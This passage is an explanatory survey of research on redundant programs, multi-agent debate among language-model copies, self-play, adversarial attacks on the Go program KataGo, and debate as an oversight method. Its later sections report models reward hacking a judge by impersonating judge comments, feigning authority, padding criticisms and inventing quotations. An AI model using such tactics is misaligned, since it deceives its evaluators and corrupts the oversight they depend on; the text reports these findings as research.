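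Some students made the same mathematical mistakes. Four compared the cosines of angles instead of the angles. This works with exact arithmetic but not with rounded numbers, since the cosines of 0 and 1 degree differ by only about 0.00015. When checking whether three points lay on a straight line, more than one student remembered only one of the two ways this can happen.

Knight and Leveson do not think the written requirements caused the shared mistakes, because researchers had already found and removed ambiguities in an earlier experiment. They suggest that some parts of a problem may be harder than others, so different people go wrong in the same places. Even the student with the most experience of such systems made several of the shared mistakes.

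People who work separately can therefore still make the same errors. The students lived in different states, had different teachers and had no reason to cover up each other's mistakes. A singleton that replaced its copies with unrelated people would still have to check whether those people were wrong about the same things.

Knight and Leveson warn that they tested only one small program, and that using more versions might still make a system reliable enough. That reliability would be difficult to check in software that lives depend on. Butler and Finelli argue in *The Infeasibility of Experimental Quantification of Life-Critical Software Reliability* that no experiment can justify assuming independence for programs that must almost never fail.

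### The same test with AI programmers

In *N-Version Programming with Coding Agents*, Ron, Baudry and Monperrus (2026) repeated the experiment with AI systems in place of students. They used 23 models in five coding tools and had each write the program in Pascal, Python and Rust. Of the 69 attempts, 48 passed the 200 tests. In the million cases that followed, two or more programs failed on the same case 429 times, while about 115 such failures would be expected if the programs failed independently.

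Many of the programs had the same flaw in how they checked whether three points fit inside a circle of a certain size. They calculated the circle that passes through all three points, but a smaller circle may contain them. For example, if two points are 2 metres apart and the third is 10 centimetres to one side of their midpoint, a circle with a radius of 1 metre contains all three, but the circle that passes through them has a radius of about 5 metres.

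Using different tools made the programs only a little less likely to fail on the same inputs. Among pairs in which both programs failed at least once, 34 of 52 from the same tool (65%) failed on exactly the same inputs, compared with 87 of 158 from different tools (55%). Different-looking programs are therefore a poor sign of independence. *A Systematic Methodology for Evaluating Failure Independence in LLM-Generated Code* (2026) similarly notes that earlier research measured how varied AI-written programs were but not whether they failed independently.

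Voting still helped. A single program failed 387 times on average, while a group of three that decided by majority failed 131 times. Of the 17,296 possible groups of three, 11,844 never failed. But 27 of the 48 programs never failed on their own, so 10,296 of the groups had at least two such members, who could always outvote the third. In the other 7,000 groups, at least two members sometimes failed, and only 1,548 of these groups never did.

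These programs came from different models, often from different companies, so copies of a single model should have at least as much trouble. Unlike the effect of a devil's advocate, this problem doesn't depend on whether anyone seems sincere. If every copy is told to protect the city from "the highest recorded flood", all of them may take this to mean the highest in the city's own records and overlook the records of the monastery upstream, which go back 300 years further.

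A designer could try giving the copies separately written instructions. Knight and Leveson describe an earlier project that started from two independent specifications and compared them mathematically before anyone wrote a program, which exposed mistakes in the specifications. Another project used three specifications in three different specification languages, but one person had written them all, so Knight and Leveson considered them independent only in their syntax. A singleton that writes several sets of instructions for its own copies would have the same problem, because they would all come from one author.

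## Experiments with copies of a language model that discuss a question

The AI systems that wrote radar programs for Ron and colleagues never saw one another's work. A singleton could let its copies compare answers before they vote, so that one copy might notice another's mistake. Researchers call this multi-agent debate. In its usual form, several copies of a language model answer a question, read one another's answers and revise their own, without taking sides or having a winner.

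### A debate, round by round

Suppose the city has 1,700 sandbags and asks five copies of a model how many lorries it needs to move them, if each lorry holds 120. A language model chooses each word partly at random, so copies given the same question can work it out differently. Three copies answer 15, one rounds down and answers 14, and one divides incorrectly and answers 17.

Each copy then receives the question again, along with all five answers, the reasoning behind them, and a request to revise its own answer using the other four as advice. All five copies revise at the same time, so none sees another's new answer until the next round. After two or three rounds, a program counts the answers and selects the most common one.

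The city could also have counted the answers before the debate, and it would have got 15. A debate among five copies can therefore do better than one copy simply because it collects five answers. To find out whether the discussion helps, researchers have to compare the debate with a vote.

The copies in these experiments have the same information, the same way of thinking, and the same assigned goal, which is to answer correctly. In the airline experiment, each student had facts that the others lacked, but here no copy knows anything about the sandbags that the others don't. Only the evaluator is outside the group, since the researchers check the final answer against a key that the copies can't see.

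### Why discussion might change nothing on average

Choi, Zhu and Li (2025), in *Debate or Vote*, give a mathematical reason to expect little from the discussion. They describe a copy's beliefs about K possible answers with K positive numbers, α₁ to α_K, where α₁ belongs to the right answer. The probability that the copy gives the right answer is

p = α₁/(α₁ + α₂ + … + α_K).

In each round the copy reads a set of answers, including its own, and adds 1 to an answer's number every time that answer appears. Suppose that the agents whose answers it reads have, on average, the same p as the copy itself. Choi and colleagues prove that in this case

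E[pₜ | αₜ₋₁] = pₜ₋₁.

In words, the copy's expected belief in the right answer after a round equals its belief before the round. Mathematicians call a quantity with this property a martingale. A gambler's money in a fair game is another example, because it goes up and down but doesn't change on average.

To illustrate the result, suppose each of five copies has a bag with six white balls, which stand for the right answer, and four black ones. Each copy draws a ball, announces its colour and puts it back, and then every copy adds five balls to its bag in the colours announced. On average three of the five are white, so the expected share of white balls stays at 60 per cent (9 in 15). If all five copies happen to draw white, the share rises to 73 per cent, and if none does, it falls to 40 per cent. Because all the copies used the same announced colours, their bags are still identical and the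 same reasoning applies to the next round.

Voting does much better than this. If each of five copies is right 60 per cent of the time, a majority vote is right 68.3 per cent of the time, and with 101 copies the figure is about 98 per cent. Choi and colleagues prove a general version, which requires only that the right answer be the one each copy is most likely to give. In the five-copy example, a round of discussion before the vote would lower the figure slightly, to 67.5 per cent, because an unlucky set of first answers would then mislead all the copies together.

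By the same arithmetic, voting makes the copies less accurate when their most likely answer is wrong. If each had only a 40 per cent chance of being right, a majority of 101 would be right about 2 per cent of the time.

The theorem assumes that copies only count answers. A real copy also reads the reasoning, and one that reads "fourteen lorries would leave 20 sandbags behind" gets a reason as well as a vote. If right answers tend to come with better arguments, and copies can recognise those arguments, their beliefs should move towards the truth. Discussion could therefore still help, but the theorem implies that it needs something that favours right answers over wrong ones. Only experiments can show whether copies of a language model provide it.

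Choi and colleagues tested their theorem by measuring the average accuracy of five copies after each round, and found that it barely changed. A martingale would produce this result, but the average would also stay flat if good and misleading arguments were both persuasive and their effects happened to balance.

### Voting and debating compared

Choi and colleagues also compared the two methods on seven sets of questions, which covered arithmetic, school mathematics, medicine, logic, common sense and the choice of the more helpful of two replies. They used small open models from Alibaba and Meta, whose names include their size in billions of parameters. The average percentages of right answers were:

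| Model | One copy | Vote of five | Debate, two rounds | Debate, five rounds |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | 72.0 | 76.9 | 73.8 | 70.5 |
| Llama3.1-8B | 62.0 | 72.4 | 69.3 | 67.6 |

Longer debates did worse than short ones. Debate beat voting on a few sets of questions, but by small margins. On the medical questions, for instance, the Qwen copies answered 80.5 per cent correctly after a debate and 79.4 per cent with a vote, a difference of three questions out of 272.

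Five copies of Qwen answered arithmetic questions correctly 99 per cent of the time when they voted, but only 67 per cent of the time after three rounds of debate. A single copy was right 81 per cent of the time. If the copies had settled at random on one of their first answers, their accuracy would have stayed near 81 per cent, so the discussion seems to have made them worse at arithmetic as well as more alike.

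Debate improved greatly when the researchers used the answer key to make any copy that gave the right answer keep it for the rest of the debate. After five rounds, the Qwen copies averaged 83 per cent. When each copy instead kept its answer if it matched the majority's, the average was about 75 per cent, which was better than an ordinary debate but worse than a simple vote. A singleton could use the first method only on questions where something outside the copies can identify the right answer, as when a computer checks a proof.

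### Copies that revise alone

In a debate, each copy reads the others' answers and also gets a chance to reconsider its own, which it could do without reading them. In *The Cost of Consensus*, Bertalanič and Fortuna (2026) separated these effects using groups of ten copies that answered a problem, revised their answers twice and then voted. Between rounds, each copy read the other nine copies' answers in one condition, solutions to unrelated problems in another, and only its own previous answer in a third.

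The copies worked on school mathematics problems with awkwardly large numbers, and on multiple-choice questions in subjects such as college physics, formal logic and accounting. The percentages of right answers were:

| Problems and model | One copy, no revision | Debate | Unrelated solutions | Revising alone |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mathematics, Qwen2.5-7B | 25.6 | 58.8 | 63.2 | 61.0 |
| Mathematics, Ministral-3-8B | 24.7 | 20.7 | 31.3 | 48.3 |
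| Mathematics, Llama-3.1-8B | 19.7 | 39.3 | 40.3 | 41.0 |
| Multiple choice, Qwen2.5-7B | 57.3 | 60.7 | 65.0 | 66.7 |
| Multiple choice, Ministral-3-8B | 53.7 | 62.0 | 65.3 | 65.3 |
| Multiple choice, Llama-3.1-8B | 46.0 | 45.0 | 43.7 | 47.7 |

Qwen's score in mathematics more than doubled with debate, but it rose slightly more when the copies revised their answers without reading each other's (last column). The copies also did better than in debate when they read solutions to other problems, though Bertalanič and Fortuna point out that those solutions may have contained useful steps in arithmetic. For Llama, the differences between debate and solitary revision are small enough to be chance.

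Discussion made the copies agree more without making them more accurate. On the multiple-choice questions, 90 per cent of the Qwen copies gave the same answer after a debate, compared with 82 per cent after revising alone, but the debating groups were right less often. Anyone who took agreement as a sign of truth would therefore have had more confidence in the less accurate method.

The Ministral copies had a different problem in mathematics, where a copy that had the right answer gave it up 70 per cent of the time after reading the others' responses. At least one copy had the right answer on 53 per cent of the problems, but the group chose it on only 20.7 per cent. The equivalent figures for multiple choice are less informative, because if ten copies guessed at random among four options, at least one would be right 94 per cent of the time.

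These debates tested argument imperfectly because each copy saw at most 140 tokens (roughly 100 words) of another's reasoning, and may often have read a conclusion without the step that justified it. Even so, the debates used between 2.1 and 3.4 times as many tokens as solitary revision. Bertalanič and Fortuna also gave a single copy ten times as much room to write and check its own work. On the multiple-choice questions, a Qwen copy with this extra room scored 6 points higher than the full debate.

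### The same model with different instructions

Copies might have more to tell each other if they approached the question in different ways. Ferreira, Liu and Zheng (2026), in *Beyond Symmetric Agents*, tested this in more than 5,500 runs with 23 open models from eleven families. They compared a three-round debate among three agents with a vote on nine independent answers, so that both methods produced nine answers. Across four sets of questions, one agent averaged 80.4 per cent, a debate among three copies averaged 84.4 per cent and the vote averaged 84.8 per cent. The debate took 1.6 times as long as the vote and used 3.4 times as many tokens, mostly because the agents had to read each other's work.

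In the transcripts, the agents corrected some mistakes. They changed a wrong answer to a right one nearly twice as often as they did the reverse, and almost all the benefit came from the first exchange. But asking for more independent answers and counting them helped at least as much.

Ferreira and colleagues then gave the agents personas, which are standing instructions to think or speak as a certain character, such as a Zen master who communicates in koans. For each model, they measured how differently it represented the personas internally and chose the three that were furthest apart. Debates with these personas averaged 81.9 per cent, 2.5 points below debates without personas.

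The researchers tested whether variety among the personas hurt the teams, since a Zen master and an accountant may have trouble building on each other's arguments. They ran eleven teams for each model, from the three most similar personas to the three most different. The teams with the most similar personas did worst, losing 4.3 points in school mathematics and 7.3 in common sense compared with agents that had no persona, while those with the most different personas recovered part of the loss. Playing a character seems to have made the small models worse at the task, and giving all three agents nearly the same character gave them a shared bias that voting could not remove.

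The harm was smaller for more capable models. With the largest model in the study, the most varied persona teams beat a vote by 4 points on general knowledge and 2 on common sense. This result comes from only one model, but it is a reason not to assume that the results for small models apply to a superintelligence.

Ferreira and colleagues also varied the agents' temperature, a setting that controls how much chance affects their choice of words. Giving the agents different temperatures made almost no difference to the accuracy of a vote.

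Nilayam, Ramanna and colleagues (2026), in *Borrowed Strength, Imported Risk*, found that copies of a model with different instructions can propose more right answers without improving the result. They gave 262 difficult mathematics problems to three copies of Gemma-3-12B. In one condition the copies had the same instructions, and in the other they had different temperatures and instructions to be careful, critical or concise.

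Before discussion, at least one copy was right on 70.0 per cent of the problems in the group with varied instructions, compared with 67.8 per cent in the group with identical instructions. But when the copies discussed the problems, a majority of the varied group was right at most 63.7 per cent of the time, while the identical group reached 67.9 per cent. As the varied copies came to agree, the share of problems on which at least one of them was right fell by about 4.5 points, more than the 2.2 points that varying the instructions had added.

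The instructions and temperatures changed together, and either may have made some copies less accurate, so the lower majority score can't be attributed to the discussion alone. The loss of right answers during the discussion is better evidence that discussion reduced accuracy. This loss resembles the worry from 2008 that rational searchers with a common aim would abandon their own starting points too early.

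### Different models, or one better model

A singleton could also replace some of its copies with models trained differently. Ferreira and colleagues assembled 80 teams of three different models and let each team debate for three rounds. For each team, they also took a vote among nine independent answers, three from each model. The debates averaged 88.4 per cent and the votes 89.4 per cent.

A team's accuracy depended mainly on how good its members were. Teams of only strong models averaged 93.7 per cent and teams of only weak models averaged 75.6 per cent. Other teams fell in between, as their members' abilities would predict. More varied teams were no more accurate once the researchers accounted for this difference in ability.

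Variety did seem to help some weaker teams. In 19 combinations of team and task, a mixed team beat the solo score of its own best member by at least 10 points, which it couldn't have done by deferring to that member. However, voting corrected more of the errors in these cases than debate did. Both methods also used nine answers, while the best member gave only one, so some of the improvement may have come from asking more often.

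Nilayam and colleagues studied how much a group gains from one different member. They grouped two copies of one model with a single outside model, measured how much the two copies improved, and subtracted the improvement that three copies of the first model achieved by themselves. The two copies gained an average of 0.5 points in three pairings where the outside model was less accurate, and 9.6 points in six pairings where it was more accurate.

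The clearest comparison grouped two copies of Qwen-7B with one of two stronger models. The copies solved 58.7 per cent of a set of difficult mathematics problems. They gained 7.9 points after one exchange with Gemma-3-12B, which was 9.1 points better than they were, and 16.9 points with GPT-OSS-120B, which was 21.5 points better. In both cases, a Qwen copy that was wrong when the stronger model was right changed to the right answer about 60 per cent of the time.

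Nilayam and colleagues summarise such results with the approximate formula

gain ≈ κ × Γ⁺ × ρ.

Γ⁺ is the outsider's advantage in accuracy, or zero if it has none, and ρ is the probability that a wrong copy adopts the right answer when the outsider has it. The constant κ is estimated from the data. The formula fits closely, partly because the gain consists largely of the changes that ρ measures. Its prediction for Qwen with GPT-OSS is more impressive. With constants estimated from nine pairings, it predicted a gain of 15.1 points, and the real gain was 16.9.

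Copies of Gemma worked on questions that require several facts, together with a Qwen outsider that was 10.8 points less accurate. When the outsider was right and a copy was wrong, the outsider still persuaded the copy 62.5 per cent of the time. But it also talked copies out of right answers, so their readiness to change their answers produced a net gain of only 1.2 points.

Most of the benefit in these mixed groups therefore came from having a better member. If the city already has a better model, it could ask that model directly. Where the outsider was better, the debates used between 41 and 87 times as many tokens as a single answer from it, and only three of nine pairings ever beat that answer. The stronger member can also mislead the others. When the researchers told GPT-OSS to defend a wrong answer, the Qwen copies scored 6.2 points lower than when they debated among themselves.

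There are small signs that diversity helps. Most members of a group with two copies of GPT-4.1 and one of Gemini-2.5-Flash were right on up to 82.5 per cent of the mathematics problems, while copies of Gemini alone never averaged more than 81.6 per cent. The researchers picked the best round after seeing the results, so a gap of one point is weak evidence. At least one member of the mixed group was right on 87 per cent of the problems, so the group missed most of the benefit that diversity could have brought.

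### How often models make the same mistake

Mixing models helps less if they make the same mistakes. *Do More Roles or Larger Models Improve LLM Fact-Checking?* (Pavlíček, Kotyrba and colleagues, 2026) summarises two measurements of this, which Kim and colleagues and Goel and colleagues appear to have published in 2025. In the first, when two models from one collection of 71 both got a multiple-choice question wrong, they chose the same wrong answer 60 per cent of the time, compared with one third by chance.

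Shared errors make voting less reliable. Suppose that one of three models is right about a question and the other two are wrong. If the two choose different wrong answers, there is a three-way tie, and the right answer still has a chance. If they choose the same wrong answer, that answer wins. This would happen in a third of such cases if errors coincided only by chance, but in 60 per cent if they coincided as often as in the study.

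Two models shared more errors if they came from the same company, had the same basic design, or were both accurate. The other study also found that models' mistakes become more alike as the models improve. A singleton made of very capable agents could therefore find it harder to get an independent opinion, even from agents it had trained separately. These figures cannot be used directly in the formula for how many independent judgements a group is worth, because they count only questions that both models got wrong.

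The second study also found that a model acting as a judge scores another model higher when the two make similar mistakes. The city would have this problem if it asked a third copy to judge between the reservoir and the levees. Choosing a judge from another model family might reduce the problem, but Pavlíček and colleagues found no benefit in their experiment.

Researchers gave models 300 claims to check, each with a fixed packet of evidence. In a procedure called a Tribunal, two agents quoted passages for and against the claim, and a program confirmed that the quotations were real. An auditor then judged each quotation without knowing which side had offered it. If the auditor's findings supported a verdict, the Tribunal issued a certificate. Otherwise, it gave no verdict.

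A larger auditor, or one from another family, did not make the certificates more reliable. Between 77 and 81 per cent of them were correct with every auditor, and their errors were no more independent of those made by a single model judging the claims alone. In this procedure, the outcome depended on the choice of evaluator (the auditor's model) but hardly at all on the choice of contestants (the models that found the quotations). The single model was right on 186 claims. Asking it five times, with the evidence in a different order each time, raised this to 196, and replacing its verdict with the Tribunal's whenever there was a certificate raised it to 195.

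### The best results for debate

Some experiments have produced better results for debate. In *M3MAD-Bench*, Li, Duan and colleagues (2026) compared a debate among three copies with a vote on five answers, on seven question sets with five text models. On average, debate scored 0.5 to 1.3 points higher than the vote with four of the models and 0.2 points lower with the other. The researchers kept each method's usual settings and did not match the amount of computation, so debate's small advantages may only reflect extra computation.

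Choi and colleagues tested two of the same models and found that voting did better than debate. The two studies used different questions, and the earlier one limited answers to 512 tokens while the later one allowed 4,096. Such technical limits can distort the comparison. Ferreira and colleagues first found debate 1.8 points behind voting, then noticed that some transcripts had grown too long for the models' memory and the agents were returning empty answers. When the researchers allowed more room, the gap almost disappeared. The same fault may partly explain earlier reports that debate does harm.

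Li and colleagues also tested a debate in which one agent is told to oppose the other. With all five text models, this did worse than asking a single copy. With Llama3.1-8B, the average was 51.0 per cent for a single copy and 38.2 per cent for the debate. In the business experiments described earlier, groups benefited from an assigned opponent who criticised their plans. But an agent that must disagree even when the first answer is right has to argue for a wrong one, and these models apparently could not always tell which answer was right.

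Discussion did best on tasks with no single right answer. In *Creative Generation via Multi-Agent Debate*, Nguyen, Nguyen and colleagues (2026) had five copies of a model produce scientific ideas, persuasive essays, stories and inventive solutions to practical problems. They compared debate with picking the best of five first drafts and with letting one copy revise its own draft. For scientific ideas from Qwen3-8B, debate scored an average of 74.0 out of 100, compared with 69.7 for self-revision and 67.2 for the best first draft. Debate also scored highest on the other three tasks.

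The theorem about expected beliefs doesn't apply here, because the copies are writing drafts that vary in quality, not choosing from a list of answers. A copy can combine the opening of one story with the ending of another and write something better than either. The evidence is limited because the scores came from an AI judge, which agreed with the majority of human readers in 81 per cent of the comparisons they checked. The debates also produced fifteen drafts, while picking the best first draft used five.

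Nguyen and colleagues tested whether this improvement narrows the range of ideas. They ran each method many times on the same task and compared the final results in groups of five, using a measure that equals 1 if all five are the same and 5 if they have nothing in common. Scientific ideas from single copies of Gemma-3-12B scored 2.69, and ideas from debates scored 2.44. For Qwen3-8B the scores were 2.54 and 2.47. Debate narrowed the range of ideas for both models, but only slightly for Qwen. Picking the best of five separate drafts caused almost no narrowing, so the narrowing came from the discussion rather than from choosing a winner.

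The researchers then changed the debate to keep the copies' ideas different. They told each copy to think in a particular way throughout, for example by logic, by emotion or by analogy, and showed it only the two drafts least like its own. The score for variety in scientific ideas rose to 3.04 for Qwen and 3.51 for Gemma, well above the scores for single copies, while quality stayed close to that of an ordinary debate. Human readers compared sets of results from the two kinds of debate and judged those from the changed debate more varied in 35 of 40 cases.

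The choice of drafts a copy read also affected the variety of ideas. The variety of Qwen copies' scientific ideas was 2.75 when they read the two drafts most like their own and 2.88 when they read two chosen at random. Quality was about the same in every case, so these copies could learn from each other without having to become more alike.

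## Experiments with copies rewarded for beating each other

A designer can also reward one copy for defeating another. The best-known method is self-play, in which a system improves by playing against current or earlier versions of itself. The two sides are assigned opposing goals, because only one can win, but they come from the same network and serve the same designer.

### How a program learns from itself

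In the board game Go, two players take turns placing stones on a grid, trying to surround territory and capture each other's stones. *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs* (Wang, Gleave and colleagues, 2022) studied KataGo, then the strongest publicly available Go program. KataGo's neural network suggests moves and estimates who will win. Before each move, a search procedure follows the suggested moves through many possible continuations.

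After a self-play game, the training program adjusts the network so that its suggestions come closer to the moves the search rated highest, and its estimates closer to the real result. If the network gave a move a 5 per cent probability and the search found it to be the best, the network will suggest that move more often in later games. Its opponent will too, since it is the same network, so KataGo must then learn to answer its own new move.

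KataGo plays both sides of its training games, so its designer knows before each game that KataGo will win, but not which moves will win. These games are enough to train KataGo to play far better than its designer. KataGo beat an earlier program, ELF OpenGo, which had won all 20 of its games against four of the world's top 30 professionals.

The copies in self-play have the same information, way of thinking and evaluator, and differ only in which side they have to win for. Self-play therefore shows that otherwise identical contestants can produce a great deal of new knowledge when they are given opposing goals and a reliable evaluator.

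### A pattern that self-play missed

Wang and colleagues trained a different opponent for KataGo, aiming to make it good at beating KataGo whether or not it became good at Go. They used nearly the same training method, but the adversary started from a random network and played only against a fixed copy of KataGo. It learned only from its own moves, and its search used KataGo's network to predict KataGo's replies.

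The first adversary tricked KataGo into passing too early, which ended the game while the adversary was ahead on points. It won 99.9 per cent of games against KataGo without search, after training with 0.13 per cent as much computing power as KataGo. The researchers then added a rule that stopped KataGo from passing too early, and the adversary lost its next 1,000 games.

The researchers repeated the attack on the repaired program and got an adversary with a new method, which was to lure KataGo into forming a large ring of stones, then surround the ring and capture it. The adversary won 97.3 per cent of games against the original KataGo when KataGo examined 4,096 positions per move, which is enough to play much better than any human. When KataGo examined ten million positions per move, the adversary still won 72 per cent of 50 games.

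KataGo usually estimated its chance of winning at more than 99 per cent for most of the game. The estimate often dropped sharply only one move before KataGo lost the ring. Yet most amateurs could beat the adversary, which had learned little about Go except how to exploit KataGo. One of the researchers, an expert player, studied the adversary's games and used the trick himself to win more than 90 per cent of his games against a top-ranked KataGo program online.

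Self-play can preserve a mistake like this. If both sides rate a ring as safe, the attacker is unlikely to try to surround it and the defender is unlikely to protect it. Few rings get captured, so the network gets few examples that would correct its estimate. Tseng, McLean and colleagues (2024) suspect a problem of this kind in *Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?*, suggesting that playing only against an opponent with the same strength and reasoning may discourage exploration.

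The adversary's success doesn't show that copies need different final goals to expose each other's errors. The adversary was trained only to win at Go, and a singleton could assign that goal to one of its own agents. But the adversary needed a different starting point and a different opponent from those KataGo had in self-play.

### Attempts to repair KataGo

In December 2022, KataGo's developers began starting 0.08 per cent of its self-play games from positions in which the ring attack was already under way. The old adversary soon won almost no games. But after more training against the repaired networks, it used a slightly different ring to win 47 per cent of games against a network from May 2023.

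Tseng and colleagues tested later networks that had practised these positions for longer. They also tried a stronger repair, alternately training KataGo against an adversary and the adversary against the improved KataGo for nine rounds. The results below are for adversaries trained after each repair.

| KataGo network | Adversary's method | Positions KataGo examined per move | Adversary's wins |
|---|---|---|---|
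| December 2023, after practice with rings | Capturing a ring | 4,096 | 65% |
| December 2023, after practice with rings | Getting KataGo to give away two stones | 512 | 91% |
| May 2024, after practice with both attacks | Capturing a larger ring | 65,536 | 56% |
| After nine rounds | Capturing a ring, last adversary in the series | 65,536 | 42% |
| After nine rounds | Capturing a ring, separately trained adversary | 512 | 81% |

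After nine rounds, KataGo could reliably beat the earlier adversaries in the series when it had enough search. The separately trained adversary still beat it, using less than 5 per cent as much computing power as the defence. People find the various rings similar and about equally easy to deal with, but KataGo did not learn a general way to handle them all.

The researchers also built a Go program on a transformer, a different kind of network from the one KataGo uses. The ring attack beat that program too. None of the repairs withstood a newly trained adversary, but they increased the computation needed for some attacks. With much more training of the same kind, KataGo might eventually become impractical to exploit. The newest network in these tests dates from May 2024.

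### Agents whose job is to exploit others

DeepMind trained AlphaStar, its 2019 program for the video game StarCraft II, through a league of agents rather than through self-play alone. The main agents learned to beat a wide range of opponents, including earlier members of the league. Other agents, called exploiters, trained to find weaknesses in the main agents or in the league as a whole. An exploiter did not have to be a good all-round player, because its role was to expose weaknesses that the main agents could then learn to correct.

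The exploiters were more like a rival firm looking for a gap in the market than like two identical players meeting every day. They still had the same designer, game and rules for deciding who won. A singleton could run a league without giving any member a final goal of its own.

Wang and colleagues suggest that programs trained in leagues may be harder to exploit than those trained by plain self-play, but that they need more computation. The nine rounds in Go give reason for doubt, because they also used a dedicated exploiter and a new opponent still found a weakness. AlphaStar's league had many more members, which may help, but a league can train its main agents only against weaknesses that some exploiter has found.

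### Debate as a game between copies

The rules of Go determine who wins, but most questions a singleton might care about have no such rules. *AI safety via debate* (Irving, Christiano and Amodei, 2018) therefore proposed a zero-sum game with a human judge. Two agents answer a question and take turns making short statements, and the judge picks the agent that said the most true and useful things. The agents learn by self-play, so they can be copies of one model.

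Neither agent has to defend a falsehood in this game, and both may give the same answer. Irving and colleagues hope that an agent will do best by telling the truth, because its opponent is rewarded for exposing lies. This depends on their central claim that it is harder to lie than to refute a lie, which they treat as something to test in each setting.

One example is counting prime numbers. There are 168 primes below 1,000, but suppose Alice uses a quick test that wrongly counts 341, 561 and 645 as prime, so she answers 171. The judge has no time to count and asks her to split the total. She says 96 are below 500 and 75 are above. Bob knows the lower half has only 95, so he challenges that count, and Alice has to split it again. After about ten splits, they are arguing about whether 341 is prime. The judge divides it by 11, gets 31, and gives Bob the win.

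A debate can let the judge check one number instead of a thousand. Irving and colleagues prove that, with perfect debaters, a judge who can do only fairly quick calculations could settle any question in PSPACE, the large class of problems a computer can solve with a moderate amount of memory, however long it takes.

Bob won because he used a better test. If he were a copy of Alice with the same quick test, he would also answer 171 and have nothing to challenge. If Bob had the better test but the judge used the quick one, the debate would still reach 341, but the judge would give Alice the win.

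Irving and colleagues tried a small version of the game with pictures of handwritten digits. The judge, a neural network, saw only six pixels of each picture. One debater argued for the right digit and the other for a wrong one, and they took turns choosing which pixels to reveal. The judge identified 59.4 per cent of digits from six random pixels, and picked the right side in 88.9 per cent of debates when the dishonest debater had to name a digit in advance. This is a large improvement, but the debaters saw the whole picture and couldn't lie about a pixel. Real arguments usually contain statements that a judge can't check so easily.

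### Training language models to win

In early experiments with language models, the debaters also had information the judge lacked. In Arnesen, Rein and Michael's *Training Language Models to Win Debates With Self-Play Improves Judge Accuracy* (2024), the debaters had read a short story, and the judge could see only the passages they quoted. A debater helps such a judge partly by finding the right passage. Helping the judge is harder when everyone sees the same problem and the debaters' only advantage is better reasoning.

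In *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF*, Kenton, Janzer and colleagues (2026) tested that case at Google DeepMind with difficult mathematics problems. One version of Gemini 2.5 Flash played both Alice, who solved a problem, and Bob, who criticised her solution. A weaker model, Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite, judged each exchange eight times. If the judge sided with Alice six times out of eight, Alice received 0.75 points and Bob 0.25. The researchers used the correct answers only to measure what was happening, not to train the model.

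Without Bob, Alice learned to deceive the judge. She claimed that problems were faulty, wrote in an authoritative tone, and inserted comments as if they came from the judge or a critic. Her reward kept rising while her answers got worse. This is called reward hacking, where a model learns to exploit mistakes in the scoring instead of doing the task.

With Bob, the judge's verdicts stayed accurate for much longer, and Alice's accuracy peaked higher, at about 74.7 per cent, compared with 72.6 without Bob and 77.3 when the researchers rewarded her directly for correct answers. Debate therefore closed about 45 per cent of the gap between the last two figures. The two-point gain is small. Accuracy staying near its peak probably matters more, since someone without an answer key wouldn't know when to stop training.

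A critic that was frozen while Alice learned worked about as badly as no critic, or worse. This is some evidence that Bob's opposition was useful because he adapted as Alice changed. But Bob also learned to exploit the judge. In early trials he wrote longer and longer criticisms and won almost every debate, because the judge favoured length. The researchers had to limit his criticisms to between 50 and 150 words. They think a critic will hack the judge unless something restrains it.

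The reward influenced behaviour more than the instructions did. Some versions of Bob were told to confirm correct solutions and criticise only real flaws. But because Bob earned points only when Alice lost them, these versions became as argumentative as those told to attack. In another test, Alice was told to give wrong answers, but during training she learned to ignore this and solve the problems. An assigned goal can therefore greatly change an agent's behaviour even when every contestant is the same model, and the change may not match what the designer wrote.

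When the researchers weakened the judge by removing its reasoning, Bob invented quotations and the judge often believed him. Letting Alice reply made up for much of the damage. When they rewarded Bob for persuading the normal judge of the truth, he learned slowly, although he could learn to tell correct solutions from incorrect ones. Apparently it was easier for him to recognise an error than to convince the judge of it.

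*Research update: RL on debate games shows proposal accuracy* (2026) describes a similar experiment on easier mathematics problems. The critic learned to attack every solution in harsh language. In debates with a second round, it would first write that a solution appeared correct, then denounce it in the final turn, when the solver could no longer reply. The judge rejected more and more correct solutions. The solver still became more accurate, perhaps because the judge was still more likely to accept a correct solution than an incorrect one. Each setup was trained only once, so the size of these effects is uncertain.

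### Whether the critic has to compete

Some of debate's benefit may come from having a critic, even one that isn't optimized to win. Arcadia Alignment's *Debate with self-play best-of-N optimization* (2026) imitated training by generating many solutions and criticisms and selecting those that did best with a judge. On programming problems and formal proofs, selecting solutions by the judge's opinion alone made them less accurate. Adding a critic reduced this loss of accuracy. Also selecting the most damaging criticisms made no significant difference to accuracy.

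This seems to conflict with Kenton and colleagues' finding that Bob had to learn alongside Alice, but a difference in method could explain it. A model in training can discover a trick that works on every problem, such as impersonating the judge, so its opponent has to be able to adapt. Selecting from a fixed set of solutions to each problem can't teach such a trick. Arcadia Alignment's main experiment also used only 28 problems, so it could easily have missed a small benefit.

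*Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* (Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal, 2026) studied models without any debate training. A strong model solved a programming or logic problem, and a critic using the same model could agree or disagree with the solution. A weaker judge then decided whether the solution was correct. In the comparison setup, the solver could defend itself without a critic.

The critic helped in three of five pairings. With Gemini 3.1 Pro as the debaters and Gemini 3 Flash as the judge, for example, the judge's score for telling right solutions from wrong ones rose by 14 points out of 100. In the other two pairings, the score changed by 1.4 and −0.2 points, which could easily be chance. The critic helped when it was better than the judge at spotting wrong solutions and the judge checked the critic's objections instead of repeating them. Replies after the first criticism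 had no measurable effect.

So a copy can expose a mistake made by the same model. Checking a solution is a different task from producing one, and a model that makes an error while solving a problem may notice it while checking. The critic in these experiments was also free to agree, which suggests that a copy doesn't always need a reward for winning to find errors.

### A fixed test and a similar judge

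All the KataGo copies misjudged rings, but the rules of Go determined the winner. When the adversary captured a ring, it won, however confident KataGo had been. A fixed test that doesn't depend on the contestants' judgment can therefore surprise everyone, including the designer, once a contestant tries the right move.

A judge that thinks like the contestants gives less protection against flawed solutions. Suppose the critic and the judge, each working alone, have a 30 per cent chance of missing a flaw in a solution, but the judge always recognises the flaw if the critic points it out. The flawed solution passes 9 per cent of the time if they miss flaws independently, but 30 per cent of the time if they miss exactly the same flaws, as it would if there were no critic.

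Kenton and colleagues note that their judge and debaters had similar designs and training data. They could tell when the judge was wrong on mathematics problems because those have known answers. In a debate about whether a law is fair, a mistake shared by the judge and debaters could go unnoticed, and the copies would learn to argue more persuasively without correcting it.

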